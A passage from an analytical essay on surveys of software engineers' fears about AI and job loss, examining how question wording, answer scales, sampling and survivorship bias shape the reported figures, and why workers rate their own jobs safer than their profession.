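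People in the industry seem to doubt that it is a good one to enter. Segal and Rachitsky asked respondents how likely they were, on a scale from 0 to 10, to recommend a career in their role to a friend starting out today. They report that 53% "would actively steer a newcomer away". That wording may be too strong, because the usual scoring counts anyone who answers 6 or lower as a critic, and a 6 is a lukewarm answer. Even so, senior and staff-level employees without management duties, who know the work well, were the least likely to recommend it.

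The first of two main objections to the argument is that AI may speed up beginners' progress as well as block it. A beginner with an agent can attempt work that used to require years of experience and ask for explanations at any hour. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a blogger's summary of the State of Web Dev AI results, notes that less experienced developers rely on AI more. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, early-career employees were the most likely to feel destabilised or diminished by AI (27%), but they were also among the more optimistic about their careers. If their optimism is justified, beginners with agents may become useful to employers sooner than beginners used to.

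The other objection is that the parts of the pessimistic view conflict. If fewer people become senior engineers, senior engineers will be scarce and employers will have to pay them more. To predict lower pay for everyone, a pessimist must also assume that agents will learn to do senior engineers' work before the shortage arrives. That could happen, since six years is a long time in AI development. If it doesn't, the outlook is bad for beginners but fairly good for experienced engineers.

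### Skills that lose value and skills that fade

Respondents most often expect the skill of writing code by hand to lose value. Among developers who told BairesDev they expected their role to change, 74% thought they would spend less time coding and more time designing solutions, 61% expected to focus on integrating AI-generated code, and 50% foresaw more emphasis on architecture and strategy. Some participants in the technostress study worried that programming skills would become obsolete. Others could not tell which skills would still be worth having, and one was unsure about "the skills I need to develop".

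This uncertainty is itself a problem, because a developer who doesn't know what will replace her present skills has to spread her effort over several possibilities, including AI tools that may be out of date within a year. Thirty-one participants described pressure to keep learning or to reposition themselves, and some were already moving towards architecture, strategy, AI-related work or checking AI output.

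Skills can also fade from disuse while employers still want them. For developers who move from writing code to checking it, this may be a more serious problem than skill obsolescence. Checking becomes more valuable as agents write more code, but developers get less of the practice that makes them good at it. Ana notices that an agent has rounded an amount at the wrong step because she has written payroll rules herself and made the same mistake. After several years of only reading code, she may notice less. A new colleague who has never written a payroll rule has no such experience to draw on.

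Developers describe the beginning of this process. In the technostress study, 63 of the 121 participants said in some way that AI had made software harder to understand, control or maintain, and 22 described having less ownership or control of code they were still responsible for. One warned that developers could lose the ability to explain why their own software behaves as it does. A respondent to Segal and Rachitsky's survey wrote, "I don't fully understand what I merge", meaning the code they approve for the shared project.

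These findings are self-reported, and neither study tested anyone's skill. The same respondents can also feel that they are getting better at their jobs. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, 82% said AI had made them at least moderately better, although their explanations mostly described producing more and working faster. If agents make fewer mistakes each year, the loss of practice will matter less in everyday work, but it will still matter when an agent fails on something important and somebody has to find out why.

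## How wording and sampling change the answer

Between 12% and more than 45% of respondents appear to worry about AI and jobs, depending on the survey. That range may reflect real disagreement among engineers, but part of it may come from the surveys, which asked different questions, offered different answer choices and reached different people.

### Six questions about one worry

The table below compares the main results. Giray and colleagues cite some of these, the 2024 figures from the Capgemini Research Institute, which is part of a consulting company. Capgemini found that 59% of software professionals saw no threat to their jobs, 19% saw a threat and 22% were neutral.

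| Question or item | Organiser and year | Form of answer | Horizon | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?" | Stack Overflow, 2024 | Yes, no, not sure | None | 12% |
| The same question | Stack Overflow, 2025 | Yes, no, not sure | None | 15% |
| Generative AI as a threat to one's job | Capgemini, 2024 | Threat, neutral, no threat | Not stated | 19% |
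| "GenAI will replace my current role" | Giray and colleagues, 2025 | Five steps of agreement | Five years | 21% |
| "Losing my job to AI" | Segal and Rachitsky, 2026 | Item on a list of worries | None | 22% |
| "How worried are you about being laid off in the next year?" | Segal and Rachitsky, 2026 | Scale of worry | One year | 41% at least moderately |
| Job loss as a general AI risk | Greif, 2026 | Item on a list of risks | None | More than 45% |

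The surveys' different dates explain only a little of the spread in their results. Stack Overflow used the same wording in 2024 and 2025, and the share answering yes rose by three points. Opinion may have changed faster since then, but timing can't explain the 19-point gap between Segal and Rachitsky's two figures, which come from the same people in the same survey.

Wording alone can make a large difference. Among the user researchers in Segal and Rachitsky's survey, 36% chose "losing my job to AI" from a list of worries, while 51% ticked "anxious about my job security" on a list of feelings about AI. Both were tick-box questions about AI, so the 15-point gap must come from the words or from the other items on each list. Job security is a broader idea than job loss, since an employer can weaken it without dismissing anyone, for example by replacing permanent contracts with temporary ones.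 Greif's statement "AI tools are a threat to my job security" therefore invites more agreement than Stack Overflow's similar question about a threat to "your current job".

Where the analyst cuts a scale matters as much. The 41% who worry about a layoff are those who chose "moderately" or higher. If only "very" and "extremely" count, the share drops to 20%, which is less than the 22% who worry about losing their job to AI. Being replaced by AI is one of several reasons for a layoff, so it should not worry more people than layoffs in general do. The order of the two figures depends on the cutoff, which Segal and Rachitsky chose after people had answered.

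Survey questions that ask engineers to tick all that apply probably understate their worry. In *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (2006), Smyth, Dillman and colleagues found that people endorse more items when they must answer yes or no to each one than when they tick all that apply. An engineer who ticks "more for the same pay" and "an unsustainable pace" may move on before considering whether she also fears losing her job.

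The 2025 results from Stack Overflow and from Giray and colleagues are more puzzling. "Will replace" is a stronger claim than "is a threat", so fewer people should accept it, but 21% of Giray and colleagues' respondents agreed with the stronger claim and 15% of Stack Overflow's agreed with the weaker one. Similar shares rejected the two claims (62% and 64%), but fewer of Giray and colleagues' respondents gave an answer in between (17%, against 21%). The agreement format may have drawn some undecided people towards yes, or some respondents may have expected to lose their role but move to another one with the same employer, which would not threaten their job. The two samples also differ, and with about 190 people answering Giray and colleagues' statement, chance could account for most of the six-point difference.

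No two results in the table differ only in their time horizon, but a simple calculation shows how much the horizon can matter. Suppose Ana, the payroll engineer, thinks there is a 10% chance each year that AI will take over her job. That gives a 10% chance within one year, 41% within five years (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65% within ten. With this same belief, she should disagree that AI will replace her within one year or five, and agree that it will within ten. If the question has no horizon, as in Stack Overflow's case, she has to choose one, and her answer doesn't show which.

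The mix of respondents also affects the overall percentage. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, 15% of founders were anxious about their job security, against 51% of researchers. At those rates, an even split of founders and researchers would give 33% overall, and four founders for every researcher would give 22%.

A survey organiser could separate these effects by giving two versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of the same sample. Nobody seems to have done this yet with questions about engineers' jobs and AI.

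### How new answer options changed a trend

Stack Overflow's question about trust in AI suggests how large such effects can be. The answer options were new in 2026, and Stack Overflow reported that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". Respondents could now say that they trusted AI when they could easily verify the output (48%), for low-risk tasks only (16%), for many tasks but not important decisions (16%), for many tasks including important decisions (7%), or not for most tasks (12%).

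The 87% includes everyone except people who distrust AI for most tasks and the few who were unsure or didn't use it. Someone who trusts AI only with low-risk work might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" on an ordinary scale a year earlier. If only those who trust AI with many tasks count, the 2026 share is 23%, which is an eight-point fall since 2025 instead of a 56-point rise.

The figures for AI use have a smaller problem of this kind. Stack Overflow reports that use grew from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. In 2025, as Our World in Data explains, Stack Overflow split the yes answer into daily, weekly, and monthly or less often. A developer who had tried an AI tool twice that year might have answered no to a yes-or-no question but could now choose "monthly or less often". Such developers may account for some of the 17-point rise in 2025. In 2026 Stack Overflow changed the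 question again, asking which kinds of AI tool people used in their role at work. AI use has certainly grown a great deal, but the exact size of each year's rise is uncertain.

### What goes wrong with agree/disagree statements

Agree-or-disagree statements are easy to write and quick to answer, but survey researchers have known about their faults for decades. One is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (Schuman and Presser, 1981) describes an experiment in which about 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions. A second, randomly chosen group saw the reverse statement, and about 57% of them agreed with it. If the two groups were alike, at least about one person in six would have agreed with both.

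Giray and colleagues' results may contain some of this. People who expect generative AI to replace their role should disagree that it will redefine the role "rather than replace" it. Yet 21% agreed with the statement on replacement, and only 11% disagreed with the one on redefinition. Unless many of them skipped the second statement, at least 10 of every 21 people who expected replacement were neutral towards it or agreed with it. Between 183 and 198 people answered each statement, so skipping could explain part of the gap. Some may simply have agreed with both statements. Others may have thought that AI would replace part of the role and change the rest, which neither statement describes.

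Wording some statements the other way round helps protect against acquiescence. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024), a study of engineers at a large software company, included the statement "I cannot be replaced by AI". People who tend to agree with statements would make the engineers look more secure with this wording and more threatened with Giray and colleagues' wording. A questionnaire with both versions allows the two errors to cancel out. The wording needs care, though, because "cannot" rules out even a remote possibility. An engineer who sees a 2% chance of replacement should disagree with both "I cannot be replaced by AI" and "GenAI will replace my current role".

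A second fault in the statement about redefinition is that it claims both that the role will continue to exist and that it will be redefined. An engineer who expects her role to disappear should disagree, but so should one who expects nothing to change. The 11% who disagreed may therefore include both the most and the least worried people in the sample. The 79% who agreed presumably include people who mainly wanted to say that they would not be replaced and had no strong view on how their role would change. Asking separately whether the role will still exist and how much its tasks will change would avoid the problem.

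Agreement with a survey statement doesn't always show how large a change people expect. "GenAI will decrease the number of available SE-related jobs" is true whether one job in a hundred disappears or half of them do. The strength of agreement doesn't help, because it mostly measures how sure people are. An engineer who is certain of a 2% decline should strongly agree, while a colleague who thinks there is a fair chance of losing half of all jobs may only agree. So the 54% who expect fewer jobs could include many who expect a very small decline. The statement that AI will make "the majority of my current skills obsolete" sets a high threshold instead, so an engineer who expects to lose 45% of her skills should disagree, as should one who expects to lose none.

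The middle option, "neither agree nor disagree", is hard to interpret. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) asked people who had chosen such an answer a follow-up question, and found that most had no opinion and had used the middle option as a polite way to say so. If the same is true of engineers, analysts should leave the middle answers out. In Giray and colleagues' survey, 17% chose the middle option on replacement and 24% chose it on pay. Without them, the share expecting replacement would rise from 21% to 25% (21 of 83), and the share expecting lower pay from 31% to 41% (31 of 76).

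Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) tested an alternative to agree/disagree questions in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. In an item-specific question, the answer options name what the researcher wants to measure. Instead of agreeing or disagreeing with "I am worried about my job", people choose from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried". The researchers used experiments in the European Social Survey in which the same people answered questions on the same subject in both formats. By comparing how consistent the answers were, they could estimate how much of each answer reflected the person's opinion and how much came from the format. The item-specific questions gave better measurements. One likely reason is that people no longer have to translate their position into a degree of agreement.

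Most later work supports this. Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much Ado about Acquiescence*, compared the two formats in an American election survey and found little sign that item-specific questions were better. Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions in Measuring Subjective Evaluations* (2022) and recommended item-specific questions. Even if the format made no difference, it would be worth removing faults such as the double claim and the vague quantities from Giray and colleagues' statements.

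DORA's surveys of software teams show that item-specific scales, whose answer options are worded to fit each question, are practical. DORA uses them for most of its questions, often with a separate "I don't know or NA" option, and asks about a definite period such as the last three months. It also asks for percentages, such as the share of software releases that cause a fault. Its 2025 questionnaire has no item about losing one's job to AI, but one in the same style would be easy to write: "How likely is it that AI will do most of your current work five years from now?", with answers from "not at all likely" to "extremely likely".

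### Why an agreement share is not a forecast

Even if a survey statement is perfectly worded, the share of engineers who agree with it doesn't show how many job losses they expect as a group. Suppose 21 of 100 engineers agree that AI will replace them within five years. If those 21 think the chance is 60% and the other 79 think it is 5%, their estimates imply that about 17 of the 100 will lose their roles (21 × 0.6 + 79 × 0.05 = 16.6). If the 21 instead think the chance is 90% and the others think it is 30%, the survey result is still 21%, but the estimates imply that about 43 will lose their roles (21 × 0.9 + 79 × 0.3 = 42.6).

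Most of the difference comes from respondents who did not agree. They are the large majority, so their small individual doubts add up to many expected job losses. In the second case they account for 24 of the 43 expected losses, although a report on the survey would probably describe them as confident.

The economist Manski worked out how wide the range can be in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1990). Suppose people say yes exactly when they think an event is more likely than not. The chance is then between 50% and 100% for everyone who says yes, and between 0% and 50% for everyone who says no. If 21 out of 100 people say yes, the expected number of lost roles is between 21 × 0.5 = 10.5 and 21 + 79 × 0.5 = 60.5. Even this range assumes that all the respondents are right about their chances and use the same cut-off.

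The obvious remedy is to ask for the chance as a number. Dominitz and Manski did this in telephone interviews with Americans for *Perceptions of Economic Insecurity* (1997). Interviewers first explained the scale from 0 to 100, with examples of low and even chances, and then asked for the per cent chance that the person would lose their job during the next twelve months. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Manski reviewed a decade of such work and concluded that most people were willing to answer these questions and that their answers were informative, though economists had long doubted that ordinary people could answer them.

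When a survey asks engineers for the probability that they will lose their jobs, the calculation above needs no guesswork, because the average answer is the expected share of job losses. Researchers can also distinguish an engineer who puts her risk at 2% from one who puts it at 40%, though both would disagree with a Likert item saying they will lose their jobs.

People asked for a percentage round their answers, mostly to multiples of ten or five, so small risks are measured poorly. A person who thinks her risk is 2% may say 0 or 5, and in a large group that difference matters. A more serious problem is that many more people answer 50% than 40% or 60%. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin argued that many of them mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea, rather than an even chance.

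People who answer 50% because they don't know can badly distort the average. If 70 engineers put their chance of losing their job at 5% and 30 answer 50% because they don't know, the average is 18.5%. Without those 30, it is 5%. On some questions, interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, ask people who answer 50% whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or are just unsure. A survey of developers could do the same with one follow-up question.

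Researchers can check whether someone lost a job, but often not whether AI was the cause, since an employer may give several reasons or none. Asking engineers for their chance of "losing your job to AI" would therefore produce exact numbers that researchers often couldn't verify. It would be better to ask for the chance of losing the job for any reason, and then for the chance of still working as a software engineer in five years.

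### Scales with several statements

Psychologists instead combine answers to several statements into one score. If the statements all measure the same thing, the wording of any one matters less. The usual measure of a score's reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of statements and how strongly their answers correlate. Under simple assumptions, *k* statements whose answers have an average correlation of *r* have an alpha of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Four statements with an average correlation of 0.6 give 2.4 / 2.8 = 0.86, while one such statement would have a reliability of 0.6. Researchers usually want at least 0.7.

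Three such scales are relevant to engineers' expectations. The Belgian psychologist De Witte developed the Job Insecurity Scale, and *The Job Insecurity Scale* (Vander Elst, De Witte and De Cuyper, 2014) reports a test of it in five European countries. Brougham and Haar (2018) developed a scale in *Smart Technology, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and Algorithms (STARA)* and used it with 120 employees in New Zealand. Wang and Wang's (2022) longer questionnaire, in *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale*, includes a part on job replacement.

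| Scale | Length | Sample item | Reliability | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job Insecurity Scale | 4 statements | "Chances are, I will soon lose my job" | Above 0.8 in all five countries | Losing one's own job, for any reason |
| STARA awareness | 4 statements | "I think my job could be replaced by STARA" | Above 0.7 | Worry about technology replacing people in one's job, organisation and industry |
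| AI anxiety | 21 statements in four parts | Fear that AI will replace someone's job | Above 0.9 for the whole scale | Anxiety about learning, job replacement, misuse of AI and humanlike machines |

The Job Insecurity Scale includes a reversed statement, "I am sure I can keep my job", which reduces the effect of acquiescence. It also covers both the likelihood of losing the job and the feeling of insecurity. An engineer may expect her employer to close but feel secure because she knows that three others would hire her. Researchers can't tell from a single item such as "worried about layoff" which of the two is behind an answer, but they can look at the scale's statements separately. However, the scale doesn't mention AI, so a high score may have nothing to do with technology.

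Brougham and Haar's scale connects job insecurity with technology and with other parts of people's working lives. Employees with higher scores were less committed to their employers and less satisfied with their careers, and they thought more about leaving. A tick in a list of worries can't show much of that. But the scale combines worries about one's own job with worries about one's whole industry, which software engineers clearly distinguish. An engineer who scores 1 on her own job, 2 on each of two related worries, and 5 on her industry averages 2.5, the same as one who scores 2, 3, 3 and 2. The average hides the first engineer's belief, shared by many of Giray and colleagues' respondents, that her job is safe in a shrinking profession.

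The job-replacement part of Wang and Wang's scale differs more from the questions engineers are usually asked. Some of its statements are about AI making people lazy or dependent, and others are about jobs in general, so an engineer could score high because she fears for translators' jobs. High reliability doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the answers correlate, not that they measure what the title suggests.

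None of the three scores can be converted into a chance of losing a job. They are useful for comparing how worried people are and finding what is associated with that worry, but forecasts need probability questions. A good survey of engineers could include both, because four statements and two probability questions take about a minute to answer.

### Who answers, and who has left

The volunteers and contacts who answer most of these surveys differ from the profession as a whole in ways that can change from year to year, though they may still be right about it.

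Many respondents to Stack Overflow's developer survey find it through the company's own site, but Stack Overflow reported with the 2026 results that 64% of respondents now visit the site less for simple questions. About 49,000 people answered in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. The developers who have moved most of their work to AI agents have the least reason to visit, so they may be dropping out of the sample as their number in the profession grows. In *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026), Stack Overflow asked respondents to share the survey as widely as possible, which brings in more people, but mostly people similar to those who share it. The company also acknowledged that some users in China might have trouble reaching the survey.

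Many respondents also give up before the end. The 2026 questionnaire had 103 questions, and only 14,428 respondents, less than half, answered the one on their attitude to AI tools. In 2025, 73% answered the question on whether AI was a threat to their job. Nobody knows whether people who skip such questions are more or less worried than those who answer them.

The most important people missing from these surveys are those who have already lost their jobs. Stack Overflow asks about a threat to "your current job", which someone without a job can't answer as intended. Only 4.6% of its respondents in 2025 were not employed, and developers who have moved to another occupation have little reason to visit the site or fill in the survey. Segal and Rachitsky point out the same gap in their survey of founders, which covered people who run a company today and missed those whose companies failed.

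Surveys that include only current engineers can show rising confidence because some engineers' fears came true. Suppose 200 of 1,000 engineers expect AI to cost them their jobs, and within two years half of those 200 lose their jobs and leave the profession. If nobody else changes their mind, a new survey of the remaining 900 finds 100 who are worried, or 11% instead of 20%. The share falls only because the 100 who lost their jobs are no longer counted. To avoid this error, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

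A survey about AI tends to attract developers who are already interested in it, as the State of Web Dev AI organisers acknowledged in the summary that beSpacific reprinted. This probably raises the reported share of AI-written code. It could raise or lower reported worry, because some enthusiasts feel strengthened by AI while others worry more because they see most clearly what it can do.

Organisers can correct part of the imbalance by weighting, which means counting each answer from an over-represented group as less than one and each answer from an under-represented group as more. JetBrains, for example, describes multiplying one group's share of the responses by 0.9 in its *Developer Ecosystem 2025 Methodology* (2025), and admits that it cannot rule out unexpected fluctuations. If 5% of a sample is unemployed, and 40% of the unemployed and 14% of the others see AI as a threat, the overall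 figure is 15.3%. If the organiser knows that 10% of the profession is unemployed, weighting raises the figure to 16.6%. But weighting works only if some members of the group answered, if they resemble those who didn't, and if somebody knows the group's true share.

A random sample can still be unrepresentative if few people respond. Butler and colleagues started with 10,000 randomly chosen engineers at one company. Of these, 337 completed the first questionnaire, 269 agreed to take part and 228 lived in a country where the study was allowed. By the end, 106, or about one in a hundred of the original sample, had followed the instructions and completed the final survey. People willing to write a diary about AI tools for three weeks are unlikely to be typical engineers.

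### How precise 204 answers are

Giray and colleagues report that 79.44% of their 204 respondents use generative AI in their work, with a confidence interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 79.27% to 79.61%. That interval can't be right, because it spans only a third of a percentage point, while each respondent accounts for about half a point.

Of the 204 respondents, 162 (79.41%) use generative AI. For a random sample of this size, the standard error, a measure of how much such a share varies from one sample to the next, is the square root of 0.794 × 0.206 / 204, or 0.0283. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.5 percentage points, either way, so it should run from about 74% to 85%. That is about 32 times as wide as the published interval.

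The narrow interval seems to come from a misuse of bootstrapping, a method for estimating uncertainty. When the method is used correctly, a program draws 204 answers at random from the 204 collected, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the share of AI users in this new set, then repeats the process, in this case 1,000 times. The 1,000 shares vary about as much as the shares in 1,000 real samples would, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The middle 95% of them give the interval, which again runs from about 74% to 85%.

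Giray and colleagues apparently calculated the uncertainty of the average of the 1,000 shares. The standard error of that average is 0.0283 divided by the square root of 1,000, or 0.0009. Multiplied by 1.96, this gives 0.18 percentage points either way, almost exactly the published width. The interval therefore measures how precisely the simulation estimated the average of its own draws. With 100,000 draws it would be a tenth as wide, even if no more engineers were surveyed.

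The problem with the paper's narrow intervals is clearest in the smallest groups. For the nine respondents from Sub-Saharan Africa, the paper reports that 54.87% use generative AI, with an interval from 53.77% to 55.97%. That figure matches five users out of nine. One more user would have raised it by 11 points, and a proper interval for five out of nine runs from roughly 25% to 80%.

Giray and colleagues do state that their intervals cover only variation within the sample and do not support claims about the whole profession. That warning about volunteers is correct, but it doesn't fix the calculation, because the variation within a sample of 204 is already 5.5 points either way. Stack Overflow's 2025 question drew 36,000 answers from volunteers, so the sampling error on the 15% who see a threat is only 0.4 of a point. That error is correctly calculated but nearly irrelevant, because the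 doubt about the 15% comes from who volunteered.

The paper's text gives no intervals for the statements about the future, but the same formula applies. With about 190 answers, the interval is 15% to 27% for the 21% who expect replacement, and 47% to 61% for the 54% who expect fewer jobs. Sampling error alone therefore leaves it uncertain whether a majority of engineers like these expect the job market to shrink, even before considering engineers missing from the survey. The 33-point gap between the two answers is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

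## Why people think their own job is safer than the profession

Among the practitioners whom Giray and colleagues surveyed, 54% expected fewer software jobs, but only 21% expected AI to take over their own role. Both expectations can be right. Suppose all engineers expect 10% fewer software jobs in five years. They should all agree that the number of jobs will fall. But if everyone is equally likely to be cut, each engineer has a 10% chance of losing her job, so each should disagree that AI will replace her. The survey would then show 100% agreement that jobs will fall and 0% agreement that AI will replace the respondent, even if no one is deceiving herself.

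If the number of software engineering jobs falls by 10% in five years, people who already have one may face less than a 10% risk of losing it. When 3% of engineers retire or change careers each year, 1,000 engineers become 859 in five years (1,000 × 0.97⁵) without any dismissals. Employers who need 900 would still have to hire 41. Everyone with a job could expect to keep it, but newcomers would find 41 openings, compared with 141 if all 1,000 jobs remained.

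Real answers show a similar effect. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked US workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. Those who used AI at work gave an average chance of 25%, but only about 10% of them gave a chance above 50%. If they had been asked to agree or disagree that they would lose their job, probably only about one in ten would have agreed.

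A gap between two agreement shares is therefore not evidence of bias. To find bias, researchers would have to ask the same people for their own risk of losing their job and for the average risk among their peers. Any one engineer may have good reasons to think she is safer than average, but the engineers in a group can't all be safer than the group's average. If 100 engineers put the average risk among themselves at 10%, but their estimates of their own risk average 4%, the first figure implies ten job losses in the group and the second implies four.

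### Evidence that people flatter their own chances

In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. For example, they rated their chance of being fired from a job as about a third lower.

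In a second study, students listed the factors that affected their own chances of eight events. Another group read such lists before comparing their own chances with other people's, and their optimism shrank but didn't disappear. Weinstein's explanation was that people think of what counts in their own favour and forget that others have similar advantages. This fits many of the reasons developers give for feeling safe. Knowledge of the business, or the need for a human to check the code, protects nearly all engineers to some degree, so it is a reason to expect the profession to survive but not to think one engineer is safer than another.

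Harris and Hahn (2011) argued that the usual method can make people look optimistic when they aren't, because most people really are at below-average risk of an uncommon misfortune. If ten engineers in 100 face a 60% risk and the other 90 face 5%, the average is 10.5%, and 90 of them are right to call themselves safer than average. The comparison therefore has to use average estimates rather than the share of people who feel safer than average.

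Polls of the general workforce find the same gap as the surveys of engineers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a random sample of 1,397 US adults by phone, 800 of them employed. The table also includes Quinnipiac's earlier results for the same questions.

| | May 2023 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed adults concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | 24% | 21% | 30% |
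| All adults who think AI will reduce job opportunities | No figure | 56% | 70% |

In 2026, 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers also expected fewer opportunities, so the gap isn't due to greater pessimism among people without jobs. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor, said people seem less willing to "picture themselves on the losing end". That may be true, but the two questions can't show it, because a worker who expects a 5% fall in opportunities can consistently answer "decrease" to one and "not so concerned" to the other. Workers' concern about their own jobs also rose by nine points in a year, so evidently many do think the news applies to them.

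Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Many of today's workers will have retired before those 20 years are over, which makes the gap even easier to explain.

### What engineers may know about their own jobs

Engineers know things about their own position that they can't know about the profession, such as how much of their week AI could handle and whether their employer is short of staff. Survey respondents may also have safer jobs than most engineers. Giray and colleagues' 204 respondents had 11.6 years of experience on average, and they included 59 project or team managers and 19 top executives.

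Suppose a profession of 1,000 engineers includes 200 juniors, and the 100 jobs that disappear are all junior ones. The juniors then face a 50% risk and everyone else none. If a survey reached only the 800 experienced engineers, they could all correctly say that their own jobs were safe and that the profession was shrinking. Giray and colleagues didn't break down the answers about the future by experience or role, so readers can't tell from the published results how much of the confidence comes from managers and experienced engineers.

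Surveys that break down their results by group give some support to this explanation. People learning to code were less confident than professionals in Stack Overflow's 2024 survey. Among the technology workers surveyed by Segal and Rachitsky, 38% of those in data and analytics feared losing their job to AI, against 22% overall. Contractors and freelancers, who have the least job security, were the most worried about layoffs. One respondent, grateful to be late in their career, expected not to be able to hire and mentor new product managers but added, "I'll be safe." These expectations are consistent because the respondent sees a danger to newcomers. But experience made no detectable difference in Vaillant and colleagues' survey.

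Differences between occupations also suggest that workers have some knowledge of their own risk. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reports that 47% of workers in the technology field were concerned about losing their jobs to generative AI, compared with 35% to 39% in most other industries. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that workers most often expect AI to replace them in occupations where early evidence also points to automation. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, workers in occupations more exposed to AI put their risk at 21%, compared with 16% for those in less exposed occupations.

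Workers may learn about the risk by using the tools. Hartley and colleagues found that people who used AI ten more hours a week estimated their own risk 3.2 points higher, even when compared with people of similar background in the same broad occupation. The more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming, while the less fearful were more likely to use it for writing. But the link between use and perceived risk is a correlation, and worried workers may use AI more to keep up.

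An experiment can rule out that reverse explanation. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave 1,041 British adults three office tasks in July 2023 and encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT. That half did not see their own jobs as at greater risk. They became more positive about AI but also more supportive of progressive social policy, and Haslberger and colleagues suggest that they expected gains for themselves and disruption for others. However, the median participant spent only 28 minutes on the whole survey, and improving an email with the ChatGPT of 2023 reveals little about what a coding agent could do to a programmer's job.

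According to the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, workers who gained the most productivity from AI were relatively optimistic about their job security, while the most worried were those who relied on it for some tasks but gained little. A developer who gains a lot may be right that she is safer than her colleagues, but she may overlook that the team needs fewer people if they all gain as much.

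People can also see their own job as less safe than other jobs. In Denmark and especially India, *What is Work For?* found that workers who used AI on the job saw a greater threat to their own job than non-users did (by 0.28 standard deviations) but a smaller threat to society (by 0.17), which a universal habit of self-flattery can't easily explain.

### What happens when workers learn their occupation's risk

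If workers feel safe because they lack information, giving it to them should change their minds. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, tested this with 3,012 employed Germans in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents first estimated what percentage of the core tasks in their occupation machines could do. The researchers then told a randomly chosen group the figure based on experts' ratings of each task, from a database run by the federal employment agency's research institute. All respondents then estimated the percentage for the tasks in their own job and answered questions about worry and training.

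Two thirds of respondents (67.5%) gave their occupation a lower figure than the experts did, and 21.4% gave it a higher one. The table groups occupations by whether machines could do at least half of their core tasks.

| | Half or more of tasks automatable | Less than half |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' figure for the occupation (median) | 75% | 25% |
| Workers' estimate for the occupation (median) | 30% | 20% |
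| Estimate for own job, without the information (mean) | 30.3% | 23.0% |
| Estimate for own job, with the information (mean) | 43.2% | 20.6% |
| Stated chance of further training, without the information | 37.6% | 44.1% |
| Effect of the information on that chance | +4.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Effect on the chance of retraining for another occupation | +5.2 points | +1.5 points |

The uninformed workers rated their own jobs about as automatable as their occupations, although the comparison is rough because it sets means against medians. Their error was mostly about the occupation, so at that stage they weren't making an exception for themselves. This suggests that ignorance explains the error better than optimism does. The information also raised an index of worry about their professional future by 0.10 standard deviations overall, and by 0.16 in the highly automatable occupations. These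 effects are small, but the information was only a single sentence and a graphic.

On average, the informed workers still rated their own job about 18 points less automatable than the experts rated their occupation, compared with 25 points among the uninformed. Some of them surely do have unusual jobs, but in a broad sample, people whose jobs are less automatable than their occupation's average should roughly balance those whose jobs are more automatable. Workers' knowledge of their own tasks therefore can't easily explain the 18-point gap. Either they were optimistic about themselves or they distrusted the experts' figure, which assumes that people spend equal time on every core task. The researchers could have separated these explanations by asking workers to estimate their occupation's automatability again after giving them the information.

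Golin and Rauh (2023) surveyed 4,284 members of the US labour force for *The Impact of Fear of Automation*. On average, respondents put their chance of losing their job, or not finding one, because of automation within ten years at 35%. The researchers then showed two randomly chosen groups the average estimate that workers in their own occupation had given in an earlier survey. They told one group that the figure came from experts at Oxford and the other that it came from people in similar jobs.

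Seeing the average risk estimate for their occupation didn't change workers' plans to retrain or switch occupation, but those whose own estimate was below the average became more interested in joining a union. Those who saw an average at least 50 points above their own estimate wanted average income tax to be 4 points higher. These results show that workers take such news seriously, though they prefer collective protection to retraining. The results don't show whether workers underestimate their risk, because the average came from other workers' estimates of their own risk. If everyone in an occupation estimated their risk at half its true level, the average would also be half the true level.

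General news about AI seems to affect people's beliefs about their own job less than their beliefs about jobs overall. Golin and Rauh cite a 2022 study by Ladreit in which information about the whole economy changed people's view of the overall risk but not of the risk to their own occupation. In *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI* (2025), Aoki, Park and colleagues told American and Japanese participants that generative AI might replace either 14% or 47% of jobs, and people in both countries revised their beliefs about job replacement. The Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that the Americans became more negative about future demand for labour but no more interested in learning to use AI.

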